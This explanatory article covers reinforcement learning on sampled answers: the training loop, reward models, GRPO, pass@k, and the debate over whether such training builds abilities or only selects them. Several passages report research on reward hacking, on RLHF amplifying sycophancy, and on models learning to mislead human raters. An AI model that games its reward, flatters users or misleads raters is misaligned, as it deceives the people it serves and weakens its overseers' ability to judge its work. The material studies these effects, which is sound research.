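# Does reinforcement learning from feedback on sampled answers make models more capable, or only better at pleasing raters?

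## How a model is trained on scores for its own answers

A large language model is a computer program that writes text one small piece at a time. It acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, when it learns to predict the next word across an enormous amount of text, much of it from the web. Developers then train it further, and a growing part of this later training is reinforcement learning on the model's own answers. The model writes several answers to a question, a person or a program scores them, and developers update the model to make the higher-scoring answers more likely. The method became famous with ChatGPT at the end of 2022, when the scores were based on human preferences. Since late 2024, developers have also relied heavily on programs that check answers to math and coding problems.

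The method now uses a great deal of computing, though what this achieves is disputed. In a talk at Cornell University, *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, Lambert (2026) presented the research firm SemiAnalysis's estimate of how Anthropic and OpenAI divide their combined computing. By the SemiAnalysis estimate, training after pretraining, including reinforcement learning, rose from 5% of the total in early 2024 to 55% by the end of 2026, while pretraining fell from 67% to 7%.

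### One question, many answers

A language model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To produce an answer, software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats until it draws a token that marks the end. The result is called a sampled answer, and its probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Because the draws are random, a model asked the same question twice usually gives two different answers. If it is asked a hundred times, it may give a few right answers among many wrong ones.

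The base model for a round of reinforcement learning is the model before that round begins. Some base models have only been pretrained, while others have also had some training on example conversations. A comparison of the model before and after reinforcement learning means little unless the reader knows which kind of base model was used.

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) compares a model straight after pretraining with a version that was trained further. Given the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the pretrained model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, named George W. Bush and then continued with text about executive orders, a convention on plant varieties and a note about the calendar for 2009. The further-trained version, Tülu 3 405B, gave the name and the dates of his two terms, then stopped. Both models produced the correct name, and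 the further training changed the text that came with it.

### Imitation and scoring

The simplest way to train a pretrained model further is imitation. Developers collect questions with good answers and adjust the model so that each next token of those answers becomes more probable. Pretraining works the same way, but on a much broader body of text. If another model, usually a stronger one, wrote the answers, this is called distillation. Either way, the answers come from outside the model and may contain facts or methods that it would never have produced.

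The model writes its own answers, which are then scored. Nobody has to write a good answer, as long as a person or program can tell better answers from worse ones. Lambert explains that imitation adjusts the model token by token towards one given text, whereas reinforcement learning uses a score for the whole response and also teaches the model what to avoid. The update acts directly only on answers the model has written, and affects other answers only through generalization.

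Recent training methods combine the two. In on-policy distillation, the model in training writes the answer, and a teacher model scores each token by how much more or less probability it gives that token than the model in training does. Lambert's talk lists MiMo-V2-Flash, DeepSeek V4 and Nemotron 3 Ultra among the 2026 models built with several such teachers, each a specialist already trained with reinforcement learning. A finished model's skills are therefore poor evidence about the effects of reinforcement learning alone. Experiments that start from a known base model and change one thing give clearer evidence.

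### The training loop

The basic procedure has five steps:

1. Sample: draw several answers to each of a batch of questions from the current model.
2. Score: attach a number to each answer.
3. Select or weight: decide which answers to reinforce, and how strongly.
4. Update: change the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its probabilities, so that favored answers become slightly more probable.
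5. Repeat, with fresh answers from the changed model.

In policy gradient methods, step 4 takes the direction in which to move the parameters to make an answer more probable and multiplies it by a weight that reflects how good the answer was. The update makes the answer more likely if the weight is positive and less likely if it is negative. The weight usually applies to the whole answer, so every token in a correct solution gets the same credit, including tokens in a false step that didn't make the final answer wrong.

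Training by imitation typically uses each example once or twice. Lambert writes that reinforcement learning with automatic checking may return to the same problems hundreds or thousands of times, and that behaviors that worked only occasionally in the base model become dependable. The gains also carry over to questions outside the training set and to some other subjects.

Many runs penalize the model for drifting too far from its starting point. A frozen copy of the earlier model assigns its own probabilities to each new answer, and the training subtracts a penalty that grows with the difference between the two models' probabilities, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The penalty guards against reward hacking, in which the model raises its score without doing what the designers wanted the score to measure. Some runs omit the penalty, including the main experiments in *ThinkPrior*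 (2026), which score answers with an automatic check.

### Where the score comes from

The scores are originally based on the judgments of raters, people who read two or more answers to the same question and say which is best. Raters are slow and expensive. Lambert estimates that in 2026 one human preference judgment costs about a dollar or more, while a judgment by a leading AI model costs less than a cent. A training run also needs scores for far more answers than people could read, so developers collect a limited set of human choices and train a reward model to predict them.

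A reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number, r, for a question and answer together. The standard way to fit it assumes that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their two numbers:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

The Bradley–Terry model, an older statistical tool for paired comparisons, converts the difference between two answers' scores into the probability that a rater prefers one over the other. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to lower its loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the rater's choice. If the reward model already scores the chosen answer two points higher, the loss is only 0.13 and the model changes little. If it scores the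 chosen answer two points lower, the loss is 2.13 and the correction is large.

The reward model predicts which answer raters will prefer from the difference between the answers' scores. Adding five points to every score would leave its predictions unchanged, so a reward of 3 means nothing by itself and is not a probability that the answer is correct. The model learns whatever features predict the raters' choices, which may include accuracy but also length, tidy formatting and agreement with the user.

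An AI judge is a capable language model that replaces the human rater. It is given the question, one or more answers and instructions for grading. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data has high noise and low bias, while AI feedback has low noise and high bias, so AI feedback is easier to start with but prone to errors in the same direction. For example, judges tend to prefer their own writing. Some developers give the judge a list of general principles, as Anthropic did in a method it named Constitutional AI. Others write a rubric for each question. One rubric, for a request to suggest five obscure artifacts for a museum exhibit, has hard rules (exactly five artifacts, each from a different culture and period) and softer ones about clear and engaging writing.

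A verifier is a program that checks an answer against a fact or a rule. If a model is asked for the sum of all primes below 20, the verifier ignores the reasoning, extracts the final figure, and gives 1 if it is 77 and 0 otherwise. For code, the verifier runs tests, such as checking that a function for Fibonacci numbers returns 55 for the tenth. For formal mathematics, the verifier is a proof checker. A pleasing but wrong answer is much less likely to score well with a verifier than with a rater, but verifiers still miss some errors. A check on the final figure passes a right answer reached by bad reasoning, and a test suite passes a program that fails only on untested inputs.

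In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the scores come from raters or from a reward model trained on their choices. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), they come from a verifier. The training loop is nearly identical in both, but a finding about one may not hold for the other.

### Best-of-n, rejection fine-tuning and GRPO

The simplest way to use scores is best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers to a question and keeps the one with the highest score. The model itself does not change, so each new question requires another n answers. Best-of-n is a useful baseline because if a trained model does no better than its base model with best-of-n, the training may have made high-scoring answers easier to get more than it made the model more capable.

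In rejection fine-tuning, the model answers many questions, a verifier or reward model filters the answers, and the model is then trained to imitate those that remain. Lambert, who uses the older name rejection sampling, reports that successful versions draw 10 to 30 or more answers per question. Selecting the highest-scoring answers overall, rather than the best answer to each question, can drop hard questions from the training data. In his worked example, with five questions and four answers to each, keeping the best answer to each question covers all five. Keeping the five highest-scoring answers overall gives two answers to the third question and none to the fifth, whose best answer scored only 0.6.

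Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) uses the bad answers as well as the good ones. It came from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Older methods such as proximal policy optimization train a second network, typically as large as the model itself, to estimate how good an answer to expect. GRPO, as the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes it, drops that network and estimates the expectation from the scores of a group of answers to the same question. In the words of *What Broke & Why* (2026), "the group is the baseline". Each answer receives an advantage, which serves as its weight in the update:

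advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose a model answers one question eight times and gets two answers right. Each correct answer scores 1 and each wrong one scores 0, so the mean score is 2/8, or 0.25. Correct answers score 0.75 above the mean and wrong ones 0.25 below it. The average squared distance from the mean is (2 × 0.5625 + 6 × 0.0625) / 8 = 0.1875, and its square root, the standard deviation, is 0.433. Dividing each answer's distance from the mean by the standard deviation gives its advantage, which is 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73 for a correct answer and −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58 for a wrong one. The update makes the two correct answers more probable and the six wrong ones less probable.

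| Correct answers out of 8 | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | none to score | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | none to score |

A correct answer gets the largest push when it is the only one in its group, but then only one answer gets that push. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, proved that with right-or-wrong scores the update for a question equals the group's standard deviation times the difference between the average directions of its correct and wrong answers. The standard deviation is largest when half the answers are correct, so by that measure the model learns most from those questions. A variant, Dr. GRPO, omits the division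 by the standard deviation because that division gives extra weight to questions that are very easy or very hard for the model. Lambert sees a drawback in this, because questions that the model solves once in many tries lose influence and may be the most instructive ones.

The top row of the table, where all eight answers are wrong, matters most for whether this training makes models more capable. Every score equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. The same happens when all eight answers are correct. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) points out that only the drift penalty, if there is one, still affects the model in these cases. If a model succeeds with probability p, a group of G answers is all correct or all wrong with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. Bay and Yearick applied this formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with recorded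 success rates, and found that the model would learn nothing from 44% of groups of eight.

Changing the prompt can greatly affect how many groups of answers are useful for training. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) reports tests of a base model with about a billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. With bare instructions, the model got 0.08% of answers right, so a group of eight would be entirely wrong 99.4% of the time. Many of its responses included the requested answer tags but put no real answer inside them. With three worked examples in the prompt, the same model got 18.3% right, and about 80% of groups were useful for training. A success rate near zero can therefore mean that a model lacks the skill, or only that it has not understood the instructions.

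Better prompts do not help with every problem. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) calls problems that a model almost never solves within a group the "dead zone". On its set of hard problems, ordinary GRPO solved only about 35% within sixteen attempts. Extra sampling does not help if the chance of success is exactly zero.

Reward models rarely give two answers exactly the same score, so they rarely produce such gaps. Eight wrong answers get eight slightly different scores, GRPO divides by the small spread between them, and the model moves towards whichever wrong answer scored best.

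### Counting successes with pass@k

To separate what a model can do from what it usually does, researchers report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If each answer is correct with probability p, independently of the others, all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that answers a question correctly 10% of the time has a pass@1 of 10% and a pass@16 of 1 − 0.9^16, or about 81%.

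The p in the formula applies to a single question, and two models with the same benchmark average can have very different chances on each question. Suppose two models both score 10% on ten questions. One has a 10% chance on each question, so its pass@16 is 81%. The other always solves one question and never solves the other nine, so its pass@16 is still 10%. Reinforcement learning can use every question to train the first model, but it can't use any to train the second, because that model's answers to each question are either all right or all wrong.

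Small samples distort the measurement. The usual remedy, from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), is to draw more than k answers and compute the share of all possible sets of k that contain at least one correct answer. If one of four answers is correct, three of the six possible pairs include it, so the pass@2 estimate is 50%. Putting the observed 25% success rate into the formula 1 − (1 − p)² would give 44%, and the paper shows that this shortcut consistently underestimates pass@k.

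For a user who wants one answer, pass@1 is the measure that matters. A high pass@k helps only a user who can recognize the correct answer, and best-of-n with a perfect verifier has a success rate equal to pass@n. At large k, pass@k comes closer to measuring whether the model can produce a correct answer at all, which is why comparisons with hundreds of samples are so prominent in the dispute. But luck can inflate pass@k, since blind guessing on a four-option question has a pass@16 of 99%.

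### The question and four answers to it

Training after pretraining clearly raises a model's scores. According to Lambert, when the Allen Institute for AI redid that part of the training for its small model OLMoE Instruct, leaving pretraining mostly unchanged, the model's average on a set of popular benchmarks rose from 35 to 48. That training included imitation as well as reinforcement learning, and the higher average doesn't show what changed inside the model. It therefore leaves open whether reinforcement learning on sampled answers makes a model more capable or only better at producing what its scorers reward.

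One view is that the training selects among abilities the base model already had, so the model more often gives correct answers that it could already have given. Another, aimed mainly at RLHF, is that the model learns to match its raters' judgments, including their mistakes and their taste for confident or agreeable prose. Some researchers dispute the first view, holding that long enough training on tasks of the right difficulty builds new skills, often by combining old ones into procedures that the base model would practically never have sampled. The most ambitious view is that models can surpass the humans who train them, because recognizing a good answer is often easier than writing one, and a verifier may not need human judgment of the answer.

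## The view that training only selects among existing abilities

For reinforcement learning with a drift penalty, the best possible result has an exact formula, and it contains no answer that the base model could not already give. Training of this kind tries to maximize

average reward − β × KL(new model, base model)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures drift, and β sets how heavily drift counts against reward. For any one question, the probabilities that maximize this quantity are

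p_best(answer) = p_base(answer) × exp(reward/β) / Z

Z is the sum of p_base × exp(reward/β) over all answers, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1. For any candidate model, the quantity above equals β × log Z minus β times the divergence between the candidate and p_best. A divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so no candidate does better than p_best.

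Suppose the base model answers a question correctly 1% of the time, a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and β is 0.2. The factor exp(1/0.2) is about 148. Correct answers get a weight of 0.01 × 148 = 1.48, and wrong ones keep their weight of 0.99. The new chance of a correct answer is 1.48 / (1.48 + 0.99), or 60%. If the base model's chance is exactly 0, the weight is 0 × 148 and the chance stays at 0. With a weaker penalty, much rarer answers become common:

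| Base model's chance of a correct answer | Best chance with β = 0.2 | Best chance with β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.015% | 2.2% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.5% | 69% |
| 1% | 60% | 99.6% |
| 10% | 94% | over 99.9% |

The probabilities of all correct answers to a question rise by the same factor. If one method of solution made up 0.8% of the base model's answers and another made up 0.2%, a sixtyfold increase takes them to 48% and 12%, still a ratio of four to one. As β approaches zero, the wrong answers disappear and the correct ones keep their old proportions. A user could get the same distribution without training by drawing answers from the base model until a verifier accepts one. On this view, training saves the user from repeating that search for every question. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) describes RLVR as a conservative reweighting of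 this kind.

### The support argument

The formula describes a perfectly trained model, and real training may stop well short of that. Wu and colleagues therefore also analyze the training process. They prove that if a model learns only from its own sampled answers, training cannot add correct answers to its support, the set of answers to which it gives a probability above zero. The model never samples an answer with probability zero, so that answer never receives a reward and no update can favor it. With unlimited samples, the trained model's pass@k therefore cannot exceed the base model's.

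The theorem rules out very little by itself. A language model computes probabilities with a function called softmax, which gives every token a probability above zero. Every possible text is therefore in the support of every such model, including a correct proof of any provable theorem. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this and use effective support instead, which leaves out answers with a probability below some small threshold, such as 1 in 10,000. Training is unlikely to sample those answers. With groups of eight, an answer at the threshold would appear in about one group in 1,250.

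Answers can cross such a threshold, as the table above shows. Wu and colleagues derive a limit on how high a single update can raise the probability of an answer that starts below the threshold, but the limit is loose. With β at 0.2 and no added exploration, it is below 100% only if the model's drift so far is less than about 0.00002. The rise from 1% to 60% in the example is a drift of about 2.1. Whether training only selects therefore depends on how small the base model's probabilities are, and answering the question takes experiments.

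### What base models solve with many attempts

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known experiments, which compared models before and after RLVR by drawing up to 1,024 answers to each question.

For mathematics, the base models were Llama 3.1 8B, three Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B, all of which had only been pretrained. Most of the trained versions came from SimpleRLZoo, a public project that used GRPO and rewarded only correct answers. The six benchmarks ranged from grade-school problems (GSM8K) to the 30 problems of a 2024 American competition (AIME24). For code and for geometry problems with pictures, the base models had already been fine-tuned in other ways, because reinforcement learning straight after pretraining tends to be unstable for those tasks.

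The base and trained versions of each model got the same prompt, without worked examples. This put the base models at a disadvantage, and they often wrote badly formatted or nonsensical text. Each model answered every question 128 times on GSM8K, MATH500 and Minerva, and 1,024 times on AMC23 and AIME24.

The trained models did better when each model gave a single answer per problem. As the number of sampled answers per problem (k) grew, the base models caught up and then overtook them, somewhere in the tens or hundreds of samples. On Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version at k = 128. Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B, two models known for strong AIME24 results, led their base models by nearly 30 points at first but fell behind as k grew. The results for code and pictures followed the same pattern.

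Those comparisons used models from different projects, so Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves, with six different algorithms and no drift penalty. They used 2,000 competition problems for training and held back 821 for testing. On the held-out problems, pass@1 rose from 10.2% to between 23.8% and 28.1%, depending on the algorithm. Pass@256 barely changed, from 69.1% for the base model to between 67.0% and 69.7% for the trained models. On MATH500, a separate set of problems, however, all six trained models scored slightly above the base model at pass@256.

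Longer training with GRPO widened the gap between the two measures:

| Training steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@256, training problems | Pass@1, held-out problems | Pass@256, held-out problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

After step 150, pass@1 rose by another 16 points on the 2,000 training problems but by only 3 on the held-out ones, while held-out pass@256 fell by more than 4. Much of the later improvement was specific to the training problems.

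The reweighting formula does not predict the fall in pass@256. Reweighting never lowers the chance of a correct answer to any question, so pass@k should rise or stay the same at every k, as Wu and colleagues prove in an appendix. The fall must come from something the formula leaves out. The cause may be that a model uses the same parameters for every question, so an update that helps with one can hurt another. Yue and colleagues tested other explanations. Raising the randomness of the trained model's sampling to match the base model's helped slightly but did not close the gap. Drawing 32 answers per question during training instead of 8 also helped slightly. Adding a small drift penalty left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much lower.

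### Problems that only the trained model solves

If training created new abilities, the trained model should solve problems that its base model never does. Yue and colleagues found very few such problems. On AIME24, Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a stretch of about 50 problems from the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the base model did not. On MATH500, 3.6% of problems were solved only by the base model and 1.0% only by the trained one, according to the blog post *Does RLVR Really Teach LLMs New Reasoning Abilities?* When given 1,024 attempts, the base model also solved the problems in that 1.0%.

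AceReason-Nemotron's developers reported four AIME24 problems that their trained model solved and its base model did not in 64 attempts. Yue and colleagues report on the project page for *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that the base model solved three of them within 1,024 attempts and the fourth after 5,120.

AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model with that many attempts can be right by luck. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems, those that a model got right less than 5% of the time:

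| Benchmark | Base model: problems with at least one valid line of reasoning | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 24 of 25 | 23 of 25 |
| AIME24, without easily guessed problems | 5 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Problems with pictures | 7 of 8 | 7 of 8 |

The base model's successes hold up about as well as the trained model's, though the AIME24 numbers are very small. The coding results also suggest that these successes are not just luck, since it is very hard to pass a set of tests by guessing. Researchers still disagree about whether pass@k at large k is a fair measure of ability.

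Yue and colleagues also tested whether the trained model reasons in ways the base model would be unlikely to. They measured perplexity, which is low when a model gives high probability to each successive token of a text. The base model's perplexity on the trained model's answers was as low as on the most typical of its own. This would be expected if training only selects among existing abilities, but the test covered only two AIME24 problems, with 16 answers from each model. Perplexity is also an average over tokens, so a long answer could contain one decisive step that the base model would almost never take and still have low perplexity.

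Wu and colleagues repeated the comparison with other models and more samples, up to 8,192 per question. Their tests included science, code and factual questions as well as mathematics, and most of their base models had already been fine-tuned on long worked solutions.

| Trained model | Questions solved before and after | Only before | Only after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B | 2,400 | 163 | 36 |
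| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | 2,715 | 56 | 28 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 86 | 26 |
| Nemotron-14B | 2,418 | 23 | 8 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus (14B) | 2,474 | 23 | 16 |
| OLMo-2-1B (256 samples, mathematics only) | 761 | 104 | 83 |

Every model lost more questions than it gained, including ProRL, which was trained for an unusually long time. But for the two 14-billion-parameter models, the losses and gains were each below 1% of the questions, and some of those questions may have changed columns by chance. With 95% confidence, 8,192 failed attempts show only that the chance of success is below about 1 in 2,700. So the base model may still solve a question in the last column once in 10,000 attempts.

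### Why distillation gives a different result

The same measurements can detect when a model has learned something new. Yue and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a distilled version, which had been trained to imitate worked solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model. The distilled model stayed clearly ahead of the base model at every k they tested, while the version trained with reinforcement learning did not. The selection view predicts this, because the distilled model learned from text produced by another model. The result also shows that further training does not always lower pass@k at large k. However, DeepSeek-R1 had itself been through large-scale reinforcement learning, and the comparison cannot show how much of what the distilled model learned from it came from that training.

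Reinforcement learning has produced new strategies outside language models. The standard example is AlphaGo's 37th move in one of its games of Go, which human experts did not expect. In slides for the NeurIPS conference, Yue and colleagues argue that language is harder to explore. They estimate that there are about 10^768 possibilities in Go and 10^10,000 for a language model's answers. Programs such as AlphaGo Zero could start from random play and still win some games, whereas a language model that started from random text would practically never earn a reward. Pretraining makes reward possible by making the model write sensible text, but it also keeps the model close to the kinds of solution it has already seen. Answers that differ greatly from those are mostly nonsense and score zero.

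Yue and colleagues leave open the possibility that reinforcement learning could go beyond the base model's existing abilities. On the project page they write that larger models and more data might change the outcome, and that much depends on how likely the base model is to produce a correct answer. Training with millions of samples might find a correct answer that has a chance of 1 in 10,000 or 100,000, but almost certainly not one with a chance of 1 in 10 billion. The slides report the same pattern in Magistral Medium, a strong reasoning model from mid-2025, but most of their evidence comes from models with 32 billion parameters or fewer.

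### Gains from useless rewards, and from no training at all

If training mostly brings out what a model can already do, the reward might not need to carry much information. Shao and colleagues tested this in 2025 by deliberately giving models bad rewards. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) recounts that the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math rose substantially even when the rewards were random or wrong. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) describes three such rewards. One gives each answer a 1 or a 0 by coin toss. Another gives wrong answers a 1 and correct ones a 0. The third rewards answers that match a wrong answer the model often gives. None of these can teach a model which solutions are right, so the improvement must draw on something the model already had.

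The same rewards often do little for models outside the Qwen family, and it is unclear what they bring out in Qwen. *Reasoning or Memorization?* attributes the gains to data contamination, meaning that the model had already been exposed to the test problems. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* also traces the gains to memorized answers, and describes layers that switch the model from reasoning to recall. If that is right, training did select something the model already had, but it was a memory of the answers. This also weakens some of the evidence from Yue and colleagues, who relied heavily on Qwen models and well-known mathematics benchmarks, because a base model that has memorized an answer will look capable at large k. Their results for Llama, and for coding problems from late 2024 and early 2025, are less open to this objection.

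Another possible explanation is the way the training algorithm clips updates. Random scores push each answer up as often as down, so on average they should cancel out. But GRPO limits how far one update can change a token's probability, and this clipping can leave a bias. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) finds that under random rewards the clipped updates mainly change the model's entropy, which is how widely it spreads probability over different continuations. When entropy falls, the model gives its most likely answers more often, which raises accuracy if those answers tend to be right. They can also be wrong, so the paper does not present lower entropy as a replacement for real rewards.

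Karan and Du did no further training in *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025). They took the base model's probability for each complete answer, raised it to a power greater than 1, and rescaled the results to add up to 1. This makes likely answers likelier. For example, squaring and rescaling probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% gives about 66%, 24% and 11%. Nobody can do this directly for every possible answer, so they used Markov chain Monte Carlo, a method that repeatedly proposes changes to a draft and accepts or rejects them according to how probable the results are.

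Power sampling uses no verifier or reward, but it takes more computing for each answer. Karan and Du report that a single answer from power sampling was about as accurate as one from a model trained with a leading reinforcement learning method, and sometimes more accurate. This is stronger evidence for the selection view than pass@k, because nobody had to pick the correct answer out of hundreds. The method found it using only the base model's own probabilities, at least on the paper's benchmarks. Later work has tried the method on harder problems.

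### An older version of the idea

The selection view is older than RLVR. In *LIMA* (2023), Zhou and colleagues proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model gains nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining. Alignment, the later training that turns the model into an assistant, then teaches it which style and format to use with people. If so, a small number of examples should be enough for alignment. They collected 1,000 prompts on many subjects, with answers that all had the style of a helpful assistant. Some of these examples came from online question-and-answer forums, and they wrote others themselves. They then trained a model to imitate the answers, without using scores.

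Other researchers supported the hypothesis by adapting pretrained models with changes to only a few parameters, or with only a well-designed prompt. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) objects that such studies show what superficial methods can achieve, but not how much of ordinary alignment is superficial. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) adds that "knowledge" and "capabilities" had no precise definitions, so supporters and critics were often arguing about different things. The claim based on the newer pass@k experiments is easier to disprove than the one in *LIMA*. It is also bolder, because it covers both how a model writes and whether it can solve a problem.

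### Where the view parts from its rivals

If training only selects among existing abilities, a base model should be able to solve nearly everything its trained version can, given a feasible number of attempts. Researchers who think training builds new skills expect to find problems that the trained model solves regularly but the base model fails to solve in thousands of attempts. They look for these problems after prolonged training, on tasks that are very hard for the base model.

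The two sides also disagree about what happens as training continues. If training only selects among existing abilities, pass@1 should rise towards the base model's pass@k and then level off, and only a better base model or outside text can raise that limit. On the view that training builds skills, the model can become able to solve new problems in each round and build on them in the next.

The view also implies that progress is limited by the base model rather than by whoever scores the answers. A perfect verifier would not help with a problem that the base model never gets right. A model could still outperform its human raters, but only where the base model could already produce better answers than theirs.

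## The view that human feedback fits models to their raters

In RLHF, the score predicts what raters will prefer. Raters can only reward what looks good to them, often after a few minutes of reading. On this view, training on their choices makes a model's answers more likely to win approval, but more accurate only where raters can tell a true answer from a false one.

According to this view, the scorer rather than the base model limits what training can achieve, so the view applies much more to RLHF than to training with a verifier.

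### Correctness, approval and the reward model's score

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, separate three quantities:

- Correctness is whether the answer is right, according to experts with no time limit or a full set of tests.
- Rater approval is whether a person with limited time accepts the answer.
- The reward model's score is an automatic estimate of that approval.

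Training directly raises only the reward model's score. If that score is a poor estimate of raters' approval, the model may write text that scores highly but that any person would reject at a glance. A developer can catch this by reading a few answers. If the raters are mistaken, this check may not help, because the developer can fall for the same errors.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, proved when training makes a given kind of answer more common. They start from the reweighting formula for training with a drift penalty, in which each answer has a weight w = exp(reward/β). For any property that an answer either has or lacks, such as being correct or agreeing with the user,

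change in the share of answers with the property = Cov(property, w) / Z

The covariance is taken over the base model's answers, and Z is the average of w. The covariance is positive when answers with the property have a higher average weight than answers without it. Correct answers therefore become more common only if they have a higher average weight than wrong ones among the answers the base model already gives.

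A slight preference among raters can have a large effect. Suppose a user states a false belief, and the base model agrees in 30% of its answers and corrects the user in the other 70%. Raters prefer the agreeing answer 55% of the time, which in the Bradley–Terry model means its reward is about 0.2 higher. With β at 0.1, training multiplies the odds of an agreeing answer by e² ≈ 7.4. The share of agreeing answers rises to 0.3 × 7.4 / (0.3 × 7.4 + 0.7), or 76%.

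### InstructGPT

OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, showed how much approval this training can win. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) started from GPT-3, which had only been pretrained. They hired 40 contractors, who wrote sample answers for the model to imitate and ranked models' answers for RLHF.

In 85% of comparisons, the contractors preferred answers from the largest InstructGPT, with 175 billion parameters, to answers from GPT-3. The figure was 71% when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. They even preferred answers from an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. For the largest model, imitation and reinforcement learning together used less than 2% as much computing as GPT-3's pretraining. Because the InstructGPT models had both kinds of training,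 these comparisons do not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

Truthfulness mostly improved along with raters' approval. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. In tasks such as summarizing, where an answer should contain only information from the supplied text, it made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Raters preferred the smallest InstructGPT to a model more than 100 times its size, but it did slightly worse on TruthfulQA than a GPT-3 of its own size.

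Some other abilities declined. InstructGPT at first did worse than GPT-3 on two reading tests (SQuAD and DROP), on choosing sensible continuations of a text (HellaSwag), and on translating French into English. Ouyang and colleagues then mixed ordinary pretraining updates into the reinforcement learning. This raised the model's HellaSwag score above GPT-3's and reduced the other losses, but the model still did worse than GPT-3 on reading and translation.

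InstructGPT also picked up its raters' tastes. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball straight at a pumpkin at high speed, it began by saying that the result couldn't be predicted accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspect it was cautious because they had told raters to reward humility. The raters agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues write that they fitted the model to the preferences of the contractors who rated its answers and the researchers who instructed them, not to human values in general.

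### Quality rises, then falls

Optimizing a language model too far for a high reward model score makes its answers worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human ratings were too expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models on its labels for pairs of answers, then optimized a language model against these smaller models and tracked the gold model's score.

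The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized model and the starting model. The gain in gold score followed one formula for best-of-n and another for reinforcement learning:

best-of-n: gain = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d × (a − b × log d)

The constants a and b depend on the reward model's size and training data, and differ between the two methods. For best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = a/(2b). If a were 1 and b were 0.2, the peak would be at d = 2.5, which corresponds to picking the best of about 1,400 answers. Drawing more answers than that would lower the gold score. Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-n formula to data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

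Larger reward models and more comparisons gave higher peaks. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did barely better than chance. A drift penalty had the same effect as stopping training early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this could depend on their settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms (2024)* reports that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train directly on preferences without a separate reward model.

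Random error in the reward model cannot explain the fall in the gold score. Suppose the reward model's score were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise with a third of the gold score's variance. The gold score would then rise by three quarters of any increase in the reward model's score, however strongly training optimized for it, and would never fall. The errors must follow some other pattern, such as growing larger on answers unlike those in the reward model's training data.

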